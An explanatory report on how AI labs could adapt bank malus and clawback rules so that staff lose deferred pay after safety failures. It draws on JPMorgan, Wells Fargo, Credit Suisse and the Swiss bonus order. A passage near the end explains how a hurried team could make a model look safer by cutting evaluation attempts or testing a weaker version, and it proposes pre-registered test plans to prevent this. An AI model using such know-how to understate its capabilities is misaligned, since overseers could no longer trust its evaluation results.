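# Deciding Which Safety Failures Should Cost AI Lab Staff Their Deferred Pay, and Who Should Judge

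## What malus and clawback are, and how AI lab staff are paid

Malus and clawback are two ways for an employer to take back performance pay when work that looked successful at the time turns out badly. Bank regulators adopted them after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI lab (a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that builds the most capable AI models) could add similar terms to its own pay, so that staff responsible for a serious safety failure lose part of the pay they expected. The lab's board would have to decide which failures count, whose pay is at risk and who judges them.

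Deferred pay is cash or shares that an employer awards now but hands over later if certain conditions are met. It vests when it becomes the employee's own. Malus is the reduction or cancellation of deferred pay before it vests. This is easy for the employer, which still holds the money or shares and can just not deliver them. Clawback requires employees to return pay they have already received or that has vested. By then they may have spent the money, paid tax on it or left the country, and the company may have to sue. An employer can also cut the current year's bonus before awarding it, which is even simpler than malus but affects only one year's pay. The term "pay penalty" covers all three.

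Regulators wanted these tools because, before 2008, banks commonly paid their lenders and traders each year on that year's profit. A portfolio of loans could look profitable for several years and then lose far more than it had ever earned, by which point the people who built it had collected their bonuses. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the major economies, issued international standards on bank pay, and national supervisors wrote them into their own rules. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025) explains that its rules are meant to make pay promote sound risk management and take account of "the timeframe over which financial risks crystallise". An AI lab has a similar problem if a weakness in a model is discovered long after staff were rewarded for launching it.

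### The British minimums

The British rules centre on material risk takers, the bank employees whose work can significantly affect the bank's risk. Under the *Remuneration* part of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Rulebook, these include directors, senior managers, the heads of important business units and the managers in charge of information security. They also include the heads of control functions, the departments such as risk, compliance and audit that check other people's risk-taking. The PRA expects each bank to consider adding any of its best-paid 0.3% of staff who don't meet the other criteria.

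A bank must defer part of a relevant risk taker's variable pay, meaning bonuses and other pay that depends on performance. It must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 and at least 60% of anything above that. The deferral lasts at least four years, and the pay can vest no faster than evenly over that period. These terms took effect on 16 October 2025, though banks may also apply them to awards for performance years that began earlier. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not think deferral is necessary for someone who earns £660,000 or less in total and gets no more than 33% of it as variable pay.

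If a banker earns a £1 million bonus, the bank defers £468,000, which is 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) plus 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). The banker receives the other £532,000 at once, though not all in cash, because at least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments.

Clawback runs for at least seven years from the day of the award. If the deferred part of the invented bonus vests in four equal yearly instalments and the share price stays flat, the banker's exposure changes as follows.

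| Years since the award | Unvested, open to malus | Paid or vested, open to clawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £468,000 | £532,000 |
| 1 | £351,000 | £649,000 |
| 2 | £234,000 | £766,000 |
| 3 | £117,000 | £883,000 |
| 4 to 7 | £0 | £1,000,000 |

The longer a failure takes to surface, the more the bank has to rely on clawback, which is harder to use than malus. After seven years, the bank normally can't recover any of the money. It can extend the period to at least ten years, but only for people in the most senior management roles, and only if the bank or a regulator has already opened an investigation that could lead to clawback. The bank must also notify the employee before the seven years run out.

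A trigger is an event that, under the written policy, prompts consideration of a pay penalty. The British minimum triggers are slightly wider for malus than for clawback. Under the PRA Rulebook, a bank should reduce unvested pay where there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, where the bank or the business unit suffers a material failure of risk management, or where its financial performance drops materially. Only the first two are minimum triggers for clawback, so a bad year can reduce the pay a bank still holds but is not among the minimum grounds for demanding money back.

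A banker who changes jobs is still subject to malus and clawback. New employers often compensate recruits for the deferred pay they give up by leaving, which is called a buy-out. If the old bank later concludes that it would have cut that pay, it notifies the new bank, which must reduce the buy-out or make all reasonable efforts to recover the money. This works because both banks answer to the same regulator. AI labs share no such rule, so a lab that hires a rival's engineer can replace whatever pay the engineer forfeited, on any terms it likes.

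### How lab pay differs from a bank bonus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish detailed pay figures before listing its shares in November 2026. Cash is a small part of pay there, at least for its top executives. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, each drew a salary of $654,167 in 2025, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Dario Amodei's total pay that year was $18 million, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. Stock and option awards made up most of that total, and his salary was under 4% of it.

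The two main forms of these awards are stock options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it becomes valuable if the market price rises above that price. A unit is a promise of a share in the future if the holder meets certain conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million units, and in July another 537,000 units. Gerut explains that the units vest quarterly over several years after the flotation, as long as the holder stays with the company. At the offer price of $83 a share, the units alone were worth roughly $244 million to each of them.

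Ordinary employees also hold a lot of equity. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical engineer owns. If the total includes the seven founders, their stakes make up more than half of it.

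While a lab is private, its staff can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy a batch of shares from employees at a set price. Anthropic was planning one in early 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). When the company floated, directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, as Michael Kramer calculated from the prospectus in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The remaining shares become available in stages over the following year, with the end of the lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell for a time after a flotation. A lock-up differs from deferral because a vested share under lock-up already belongs to the employee,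 so the company cannot cancel it by malus and needs a clawback clause to get it back.

Bank bonuses and lab equity differ mainly in when somebody judges the work. A bank reviews the past year, decides on a bonus and then withholds part of it, whereas a lab commonly grants equity in advance and releases it on a fixed schedule. For example, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received options on 1.4 million shares when he joined in 2024, according to KSL. If vesting depends only on staying at the lab, nobody has to check later how the employee's decisions turned out. The lab already defers pay, which regulators had to force banks to do, but it may not review the employee's work before the shares vest.

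Equity already punishes some safety failures, because employees who own shares lose money when a disaster lowers the share price. But the size of each person's loss depends on how many shares they own, so a cleaner with old stock could lose more than the manager who waived a test. If investors don't react to a failure, employees lose nothing through their shares. Shares also reward growth, even when it came from neglecting safety.

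Equity also makes it harder to work out how much to recover. A policy could take back the shares themselves or their value on the day they vested. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, so the two amounts could differ by a fifth within a week. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding, and a board would need to know whether a founder who has donated a share still owes its value. Terms written for a cash bonus don't cover either question.

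### What counts as a safety commitment

British bank triggers cover misconduct, error and failures of risk management, and a bank can check for these against its internal rules and limits. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the lab tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework typically sets thresholds for a few abilities that could do grave harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. The lab tests new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the lab commits to certain protections before release, and sometimes before further development. These might be filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security around the model's weights, the files that would let a thief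 run the model independently. A board that wants to tie pay to safety therefore has a written standard to start from, but the lab wrote it and can amend it, and much of it requires judgement, for example about whether a safeguard is good enough.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about taking pay back

The obvious place to look for a clawback policy at Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in the United States. The law firm Cooley's guide *Executive Compensation* explains that the pay section of such a statement covers only executive officers, including their pay, equity awards, deferred compensation and what they get on leaving. Of Anthropic's seven founders, only the two Amodeis count as executive officers. For everyone else, the important terms are in the equity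 plans and individual award agreements. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed equity plans and severance terms among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement.

Press accounts of the Amodeis' new units describe two conditions, the flotation and continued employment. Neither concerns safety, and neither lets the company recover a share once it has vested. Employees other than the founders also receive a special class of stock with limited votes and no economic rights. Rijo reports that they forfeit this stock if they go to work for a rival, but they would lose only their votes. As a Nasdaq company, Anthropic must also have a policy for recovering executives' incentive pay after an accounting restatement, but a safety failure would not trigger it.

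The reported terms include no safety trigger, but Anthropic may have one elsewhere, because the conditions on two executives' units are only a small part of an equity plan. American plans often let the company cancel awards for serious misconduct, and many make every award subject to any recovery policy the board adopts later. OpenAI grants equity under its own documents, and Anthropic's terms are not evidence of what those contain.

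If the plan has that last kind of clause, the board may be able to attach a safety trigger to unvested shares that staff already hold. Otherwise, it would probably need each holder's consent, or would have to start with new grants and wait some years before much of the company's unvested equity carried the new terms.

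## How banks decided three hard cases

JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse each took pay back from staff after a large public failure. Each bank chose the penalties itself, under its own pay terms, much as an AI lab's board would. The Swiss government made a fourth decision in 2023, when it cut the bonuses of about 1,000 Credit Suisse managers without examining what each had done. Switzerland's highest court upheld the cuts in October 2026.

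### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was responsible for investing the bank's spare cash at low risk. In early 2012 its London traders built up positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions grew so large that the bank couldn't easily unwind them, as Financial Advisor explained, and they earned one trader, Bruno Iksil, the nickname "the London Whale". When the trades came to light in April, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called them a "tempest in a teapot", as Lincoln Daily News later reported. The bank disclosed a loss on 10 May. The estimate rose from about $2 billion that month to $5.8 billion by July and eventually to more than $6.2 billion.

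The bank already had a policy for recovering pay after a loss of this kind. Employees could lose an equity award if the bank determined that they had caused it material financial harm, according to PBS, which took the terms from the bank's annual statement to shareholders. Under that test, the bank didn't have to prove dishonesty. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) describes additional recovery terms for the top management group and the senior staff with primary responsibility for risk. JPMorgan could take back at most two years' pay, according to CNNMoney's *Who's paying for JPMorgan's loss?* (2012).

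Michael Cavanagh, a senior executive who reported to Dimon, led the investigation with a task force of managers and outside lawyers. A committee of directors oversaw the task force. The committee hired its own lawyers and an expert adviser, did its own interviews and read the documents. It agreed with the substance of the managers' report.

The bank imposed the main penalties months before either group had finished. On 13 July 2012 the task force presented its first findings in JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), which described the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as poor. JPMorgan announced the clawbacks the same day. The final reports came out on 16 January 2013.

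Iksil, his fellow trader Javier Martin-Artajo and their boss Achilles Macris each lost two years' total pay, the maximum, and left without severance, according to Harvard Business Review's *Two Cheers for JP Morgan's "Clawbacks"* (2012). Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, offered to give up two years' pay as well, and the bank accepted. She had earned $15 million for 2010 and $14 million for 2011, so she gave up about $29 million if those were the years covered. CNNMoney noted that critics had already objected when the bank let her retire in May and keep an exit package worth $27 million. Altogether, JPMorgan recovered more than $100 million, according to a Bloomberg story that ABF Journal relayed. That is about 1.6% of the loss.

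The bank also sued Martin-Artajo in the High Court in London in October 2012 and settled with him the following January, The Independent reported. It sued shortly after announcing the clawbacks, according to City A.M.'s *Dimon's bonus slashed on London Whale losses*, and declined to comment on the settlement. If the dispute was about his pay, as the timing suggests, the case shows that enforcing a clawback can take months.

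When the task force finished, it put much of the blame on three senior people: Drew, for failing to supervise the trades properly; Barry Zubrow, the former head of risk, for setting up the risk function badly; and Douglas Braunstein, the former chief financial officer, for allowing weak financial controls. Of the three, only Drew was among the people whose clawbacks the bank had announced in July. The task force didn't trace the loss to any single act or omission, as International Business Times' *JPMorgan Slashes Dimon's Pay and Overhauls CIO Risk Management* reported, and it saw no fundamental flaw in how the bank paid the office's staff.

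The board dealt with Dimon separately, setting his pay for 2012 at $11.5 million, half of the $23 million he had received for 2011. His salary stayed at $1.5 million. The whole cut came from his bonus, which fell to $10 million, all in restricted stock units. The board also delayed the vesting of 2 million options from 2008 by up to 18 months. Dimon returned no pay from earlier years, so none of this was clawback. In explaining the decision, JPMorgan Chase accepted that he bore "ultimate responsibility" for the failures, but the board also gave weight to record profits of $21.3 billion and to his forceful response once he understood how serious the problem was.

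The effect on Dimon's pay didn't last long. He received $20 million for 2013, though most of the bank's employees got no increase that year because legal bills had reduced profits. The decision came through the board's compensation committee, which sets senior pay, under Lee Raymond, a former head of Exxon Mobil, as BenefitsPRO (2014) reported. Matt Zames and Daniel Pinto, two executives who helped clean up the trades, each received $17 million for 2012, more than Dimon, according to American Banker. In its announcement, the bank mentioned no penalty for any director, although the directors' committee recommended changes to how the board supervises risk.

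Critics focused on who had written the report. Fortune (2013) noted that Dimon was the chief author's direct boss, and quoted a passage in which the task force described its views of Dimon as consistent with "the conclusions he himself has reached". The directors' committee had its own advisers, which partly answers this objection, but it still relied on an initial account from people who were assessing Dimon while their careers depended on him.

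The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gave a harsher account in March 2013, two months after the board set Dimon's pay. In a bipartisan 307-page report, the senators accused the bank of trying to hide the losses from regulators and the public, as the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported. Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, described a trading operation that "piled on risk, ignored limits on risk-taking, hid losses". The senators also criticised the bank's federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for failing to discover the trades.

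The board had settled the chief executive's bonus before the senators alleged concealment, which is a more serious charge than poor judgement. JPMorgan had warned in a footnote to its January announcement that regulators running their own investigations might draw different conclusions from the facts. But the announcement did not indicate that the board would reopen anyone's pay if they did.

### Wells Fargo and the false accounts

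Wells Fargo's failure built up over years through many small acts. Under pressure to meet sales targets, thousands of branch staff opened possibly as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorisation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million to settle their investigations.

By then Wells Fargo had already dismissed some 5,300 employees, most of them junior, over five years for their sales practices. The directors maintained that they didn't know this number until regulators announced the settlement, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. If that is right, the bank fired about 1,000 people a year for the same kind of misconduct without its board learning how widespread the problem was. Branch staff probably had little or no deferred pay,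 so the bank had few ways to penalize them short of dismissal.

The executives were paid largely in stock, so the board had awards it could cancel. Within weeks of the settlement, it took away unvested awards worth about $41 million from John Stumpf, the chief executive, and $19 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. Tolstedt had stepped down from that job two months before the settlement, still holding many stock options. She would lose them if her departure counted as a dismissal for cause, meaning for serious wrongdoing. In April 2017 the board decided it had grounds to treat it that way, and she lost options worth $47 million. The board also clawed back another $28 million from Stumpf.

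Wells Fargo (2017) reported pay actions against executives totaling more than $180 million, about three-quarters of which fell on Stumpf and Tolstedt. An AI lab could use the same method against someone who left before a failure came to light, but only if its equity terms let the board reconsider the reason for a departure afterwards. If a person's good-leaver status becomes final on their last day of work, any shares they keep are much harder to recover.

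A committee of four directors investigated with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). A California State Assembly paper lists the board's chair and vice-chair and the chair of its risk committee among the committee's members. All four directors counted as independent because none was an executive, but a director who chairs the risk committee has an obvious interest in how a report on a risk management failure describes what the board knew.

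The directors blamed a high-pressure sales culture and, above all, Tolstedt. Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* quotes their report as saying that she "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information". The directors found that she had tried to stop colleagues from escalating investigations into sales practices and had withheld information from the board about how many employees the bank was dismissing. They also criticised Stumpf for being slow to question the sales practices.

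If Tolstedt did hold back those numbers, the board was relying on a warning from the person who had the most to lose by giving it. A lab's board could easily end up in the same position if the head of a product team decides which test results reach the board.

The directors who had overseen all this received no penalty, and many commentators thought the inquiry had been designed to protect them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that the report had failed in all its aims, which were to find the root causes, prevent a repetition and restore trust. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended opposing 12 of the bank's 15 directors at the annual meeting that month. The 12 included the chairman, Stephen Sanger, who had led the inquiry and had sat on the board since 2003, as Financial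 Advisor noted. Shareholders re-elected all 15, some narrowly.

Regulators took longer to act against individuals. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced a settlement in which Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban from banking and paid $17.5 million. Tolstedt accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty in 2023. The board had taken far more money from each of them years earlier, but it had no power to ban them from the industry.

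### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a private firm that invested the wealth of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang and his family. It borrowed from several banks to take enormous positions in shares. When the share prices fell in March 2021, the banks demanded more collateral than Archegos could provide, and it defaulted. Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse had returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos shortly before the collapse. The bank lost about $5.5 billion, far more than its Wall Street competitors.

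The board appointed a special committee of four directors, who hired the law firm Paul, Weiss. According to Paul, Weiss (2021), the review took three months, and its advisers included a former investment banker and risk manager. Fortune (2021) reported that the lawyers held more than 80 interviews and obtained over 10 million documents. Credit Suisse published their findings in full at the end of July, about four months after the default.

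Paul, Weiss found no evidence of fraud or illegal conduct by the bank or any individual. The lawyers also did not think that the bank lacked risk controls. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists at least half a dozen units and committees with specific responsibility for watching the kinds of risk that Archegos posed. The bank's systems had picked up the risks, which the lawyers said "were identified and were conspicuous". The staff who ran the business ignored them, and the risk managers failed to insist on action. According to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*, each of the unit's two co-heads believed that the other was in charge of the relevant business.

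Credit Suisse penalised 23 people. It dismissed nine of them and imposed about $70 million in financial penalties, through "up to 100% malus" and some clawback, according to the bank's statement as reported in FX News Group's *Investigation into Archegos finds risk management failure at Credit Suisse*. The penalties equalled 1.3% of the loss and averaged about $3 million a person, but the bank gave only the total, and individual amounts may have varied a great deal. The head of its investment bank and its chief risk officer had already left in April. The bank promised a full account of the effects on pay in its next annual pay report, including what it called implicit consequences, which would presumably cover people whose bonuses were smaller that year.

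The Credit Suisse case is probably the closest of the three to what a lab would face. The bank had controls and warnings, as would a lab with a safety framework whose staff saw a worrying test result and carried on. If the bank's pay terms had allowed penalties only for fraud or breaking the law, it could have penalised nobody, given the lawyers' findings. It could act because the terms also covered bad management. But responsibility was hard to assign because so many units were involved, and the bank has never published how it divided $70 million among 23 people.

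*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a commentary on Risk.net, identified a gap in the investigation. American rules for dealers in swaps, the contracts through which Archegos took its positions, require a governing body to review quarterly reports on risk exposures. The lawyers' report didn't identify who at Credit Suisse had that duty. David Mathers, the chief financial officer, was also chief executive of the two subsidiaries that held the trades, and he sat on the committee that should have heard about Archegos's repeated limit breaches. The commentary didn't establish that Mathers had seen the quarterly reports. It argued that an inquiry whose scope the bank had set could omit such a question, and that only a regulator could compel an answer.

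### The Swiss government's bonus order

Credit Suisse itself failed two years later, in March 2023, when its customers lost confidence. On 19 March its larger rival, UBS, agreed to take it over with the government's help. Credit Suisse drew 168 billion francs in emergency liquidity that month and later repaid all of it. Under Article 10a of the Swiss Banking Act, the government must restrict bonuses at a systemically important bank that takes state aid.

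The Swiss finance ministry suspended some of Credit Suisse's deferred pay on 21 March (Federal Council, 2023). On 23 May it cancelled all outstanding bonuses for the executive board, half for managers one level below the board, and a quarter for those two levels below. In *Federal Council measures concerning variable remuneration at Credit Suisse/UBS* (Federal Department of Finance, 2024), the ministry argued that responsibility lay at the top and that wider cuts might have driven away staff the bank needed during the takeover.

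The Swiss order used a no-fault trigger, which imposes a penalty once an event has happened, whoever was to blame. The three banks had used fault-based triggers, which require that the person acted wrongly or carelessly, though Dimon's bonus cut is a borderline case because it rested partly on his position as chief executive. Under the Swiss order, the size of a manager's cut depended on rank. British rules can also reach staff who were only indirectly responsible, but they still take each person's role into account.

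The government's cuts were small compared with what staff had already lost through the fall in Credit Suisse's share price. The bank had awarded them deferred pay worth 2.76 billion francs, but its value had dropped to 635 million by the time of the order. The cuts removed a further 62 million from just over 1,000 people. Staff lost another 356 million because part of their deferred pay was in AT1 instruments, a type of bond that a regulator can write off in a crisis. These losses fell on employees at every level, including those with no say in how the bank was run.

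Article 10a gave the government no power to reclaim pay that the bank had already handed over, so the ministry could only tell Credit Suisse to examine whether it could recover any from present and former top executives. World Radio Switzerland reported that the Federal Council later concluded such claims would have little chance of success. The bank's directors received fixed fees, so they had no bonuses to cut.

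A group of managers appealed on 29 June 2023. LawInside explained that the Federal Administrative Court first had to consider whether they could challenge an order that the ministry had addressed to their employer. The court then ruled for the managers in a test case with twelve appellants. Its *Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023* (2025) gives two reasons that are relevant to any scheme of this kind. First, contractual bonuses count as property under the Swiss constitution, so the state needs a clear law to take them away. Second, the judges read Article 10a as allowing the state only to suspend bonuses while the aid lasted, and the aid had ended by August 2023.

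The judges also commented on fault, though they didn't regard it as legally relevant. None of the twelve had sat on the executive board. The ministry and UBS argued that everyone in the top three tiers shared responsibility for the bank's strategy and its failure, but they couldn't show that any of the twelve had endangered the bank by acting wrongly or failing to act.

The ministry and UBS appealed, and in July 2025 the Federal Supreme Court kept the managers' payments frozen while it considered the case, as Bluewin reported in *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers*.

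On 15 October 2026, the Supreme Court published a judgment reversing the lower court. Blick's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The judges read the Swiss law's reference to the whole period of state support as a limit on when the government may act, and held that a cut made in that period can be permanent. They found support in the government's original explanation of the law to parliament, which mentioned cancelling bonuses altogether. The power also covered bonuses for earlier years, when the bank's problems were building up. According to La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026), it made no difference that Credit Suisse had since repaid the aid.

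The managers had also argued that the cuts were a punishment, which would normally require proof of what each of them had done. The court disagreed and held that the law's purpose is preventive. It also found the cuts proportionate. They averaged 68,000 francs a person, or roughly 5% of average cash pay in the last year of employment, which was about 1.4 million francs. The judges also noted that the managers had notice, through reservations in their pay plans, that cuts were possible.

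For a lab, the wording of the pay plans is the most useful part of the judgment, because a lab has no law like Article 10a and would have to rely entirely on what employees agreed to when they accepted their equity. The ruling gives some support to a modest no-fault cut for senior people if the plan warns them clearly and the stated purpose is to prevent failures. It doesn't give the same support to taking most of someone's wealth, and Swiss law wouldn't bind a Californian court in any case.

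In the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, the journalist Michael Heim welcomed the decision (*Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). He argued that a bonus should be extra pay for special performance or good times, and that a bank in need of rescue has had neither. That reasonably describes a yearly bank bonus, but it fits lab equity less well, since many employees accept shares in place of a higher salary and see them as ordinary pay.

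### How the decisions compare

Each of these penalties followed harm that was already public. JPMorgan and Credit Suisse had lost billions, Wells Fargo had just paid a fine, and the Swiss government had rescued a bank. No board in these cases cut anyone's pay over a dangerous position that was caught before it lost money. A lab that copied the banks' practice would probably also wait for a disaster, even though the failures it most wants to prevent could do far more damage than its staff's shares could pay for.

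The banks could also measure the failure in money, which helped them judge how serious it was. AI labs have no such figure for a skipped safety test or a stolen model that nobody has yet misused. But the banks don't seem to have tied penalties to the amount. JPMorgan and Credit Suisse each recovered between 1% and 2% of their losses, while Wells Fargo took nearly as much from its executives as it had paid in the settlement.

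Acting quickly also had a drawback, because JPMorgan penalised the traders within about two months, before it knew how much it had lost. Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse each finished a full investigation before announcing their largest penalties, but they chose the investigators and set the questions, and critics attacked both banks for what the reports left out. That control over the investigations is a reason to have more independent people decide.

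The table gives the times from the first public disclosure of each failure.

| Case | Trigger | Fault found | Who decided | Speed | Most senior people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, London Whale | Trading loss of $6.2 billion | Poor judgement and supervision, with no single cause | The bank for the clawbacks, the board for the chief executive's bonus | 2 months for the traders, 8 months for the chief executive | Chief executive, through a bonus cut |
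| Wells Fargo, false accounts | Unauthorised accounts and a $185 million settlement | Sales culture, and a retail head who kept information from the board | The board | Under a month for the first forfeitures, 7 months for the rest; junior dismissals came up to 5 years earlier | Chief executive, through malus and clawback |
| Credit Suisse, Archegos | Client default costing $5.5 billion | Serious management failure, but no fraud | The bank, after an inquiry by four directors and a law firm | 4 months | Senior executives, nine of whom lost their jobs |
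| Credit Suisse, Swiss order | State aid to the bank | None required | The Swiss government | 2 months for the order, about 3½ years until the final ruling | The whole executive board and the two tiers below it |

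## Writing the list of events that can cost staff deferred pay

Credit Suisse could penalise staff over Archegos without evidence of fraud because its pay terms also covered bad management. A lab's board will also depend on its written terms, so it has to decide before anything goes wrong which events should make it consider a pay penalty. The British rules for banks make a good first draft because they are short and cover failures of judgement as well as misconduct.

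### Starting from the British triggers

The three minimum triggers for malus in the PRA Rulebook are "reasonable evidence of employee misbehaviour or material error", a "material failure of risk management" and a "material downturn" in financial performance.

Misbehaviour and error apply to a lab almost unchanged. An engineer misbehaves by faking a safety test and makes an error by accidentally testing the wrong version of a model. The error is material if it leads the lab to release a dangerous model. The rule requires reasonable evidence, not proof, so a committee can act before a court or regulator has finished its own inquiry.

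Failure of risk management is the most useful of the three for a lab. Under official guidance on the PRA Rulebook, such a failure counts even if the bank loses no money. A lab with the same term could act when a model escapes its controls, even if nobody is harmed. But the phrase gives an engineer little idea of what to avoid. Sensible people could disagree about whether cutting a week of testing was a failure of risk management or an ordinary scheduling decision, so the lab needs to define the term.

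The list should leave out financial downturns. A lab that delays a launch because a model failed a safety test may lose months of revenue, and including downturns would then penalise staff for being careful.

### Five kinds of event at an AI lab

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared labs' safety frameworks in 2024. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all of them contained the same basic promises about testing and safeguards. A list of triggers can follow those promises, and should also include incidents and hiding problems.

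| Event | Definition | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the safety framework | The lab did something its framework forbids or left out something it requires | The framework in force that day and the written approval for the decision |
| Evaluation skipped, late or weakened | A required test did not happen, finished after the decision it should have informed, or understated what the model can do | A test plan dated before the results, and logs of the model version, settings and finishing time |
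| Incident | A model caused serious harm or escaped its operators' control, or someone stole its weights | Security logs, a timeline and any report to a regulator |
| Release or internal use without required safeguards | Staff gave people or other software access to a model before the required protections were working | Access logs and the settings of each safeguard at the time |
| Concealment or failure to escalate | Someone hid or altered safety information, or knew of a serious problem and did not pass it on | Messages, incident tickets and successive drafts of reports |

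In California, following the framework is also a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework and comply with it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. It sets penalties for those that don't.

The difficulty is deciding what a framework requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in applying the law. If a framework calls for "adequate" protection, staff can interpret the word in whatever way allows the launch. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute of this sort over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. One remedy is for someone outside the product team to write down their interpretation of any unclear passage before the launch decision.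 The committee could then give little weight to any interpretation that first appears after a complaint.

Skipped and late tests are easy to prove from dates. A weakened test is harder to prove, because testers have to choose how many attempts, how much time and which tools to give the model. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. A team in a hurry could make the model look much safer by cutting the number of attempts, without reporting anything false. It could also test an early, weaker version of the model. The lab can prevent both by specifying the model version and test settings in a plan before anyone sees a result, and by recording the reason for every later change.

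Staff might also avoid a bad result by never scheduling the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns of a similar problem in law. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly. A pay policy should therefore include missing tests in its list of events, even if the model later proves harmless.

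The main uncertainty with incidents is how serious an event must be to count. The people who caused it may be the first to classify it, and they could call a break-in a "service disruption" or split one large failure into several small ones. The policy should count linked events together, and someone from another team should set the severity level.

The safeguards trigger depends on what counts as a release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for development or evaluation. A lab could run a powerful model on its own systems for months without deploying it in this sense, or give it to business partners and call the arrangement an evaluation. The law requires a framework to describe how the lab reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively". A pay policy can avoid the problem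 by basing the trigger on access. Once anyone outside the test team can run the model, the safeguards for that kind of use must be working, whatever the lab calls the launch.

Bank supervisors already deal with failure to escalate. The guidance on the PRA Rulebook extends penalties to people who knew of a failure, or could reasonably have been expected to know, and did too little to report or address it. It is hard to tell someone who buried a warning from someone who honestly thought it unimportant. SB 53 makes a similar distinction for companies. Its ban on misleading statements does not apply to those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

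People can also obey a duty to report while defeating its purpose. They can discuss a problem only in person, label a finding "preliminary" until after the launch, or send the safety team so many minor reports that nobody notices the serious one. A better policy would require them to tell a named person plainly what the problem is and which decision it affects. It would also have to protect people who report their own mistakes, or they would stay silent for fear of losing their deferred pay.

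### Precise rules and broad standards

The board can write each trigger as a precise rule or as a broad standard. A rule specifies in advance what staff must do, for example "nobody may release a model until the head of safety has signed the test report". A standard, such as "staff must test a model adequately before release", leaves the committee to judge afterwards whether they did.

Staff can tell whether they are following a rule, and the committee can apply it the same way to popular and unpopular colleagues. But a rule covers only what its drafters thought of. The head of safety could comply by signing a report on a useless test, and a rule that names a particular test becomes pointless once nearly every model passes or fails it. A standard such as "adequate testing" can cover useless tests and dangers nobody foresaw. However, almost any amount of testing looks inadequate after a disaster,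 and a committee that wants to spare someone can usually find the testing adequate.

Britain's PRA Rulebook requires "specific criteria" for malus and clawback. Under the accompanying guidance, those criteria should be "indicative and non-exhaustive", and the remuneration committee should keep full discretion to add others. Specific criteria warn staff and make it harder for a committee to ignore an awkward case. Because the list is open, a banker who endangers the bank in a way nobody listed can still lose pay.

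The guidance gives a related reason in discussing long-term incentive plans, which pay out according to results over several years. Numerical measures may miss risks that people using discretion would catch, but a plan that relies on discretion alone may give staff less incentive to control risk. The PRA therefore expects firms to control and document the use of discretion.

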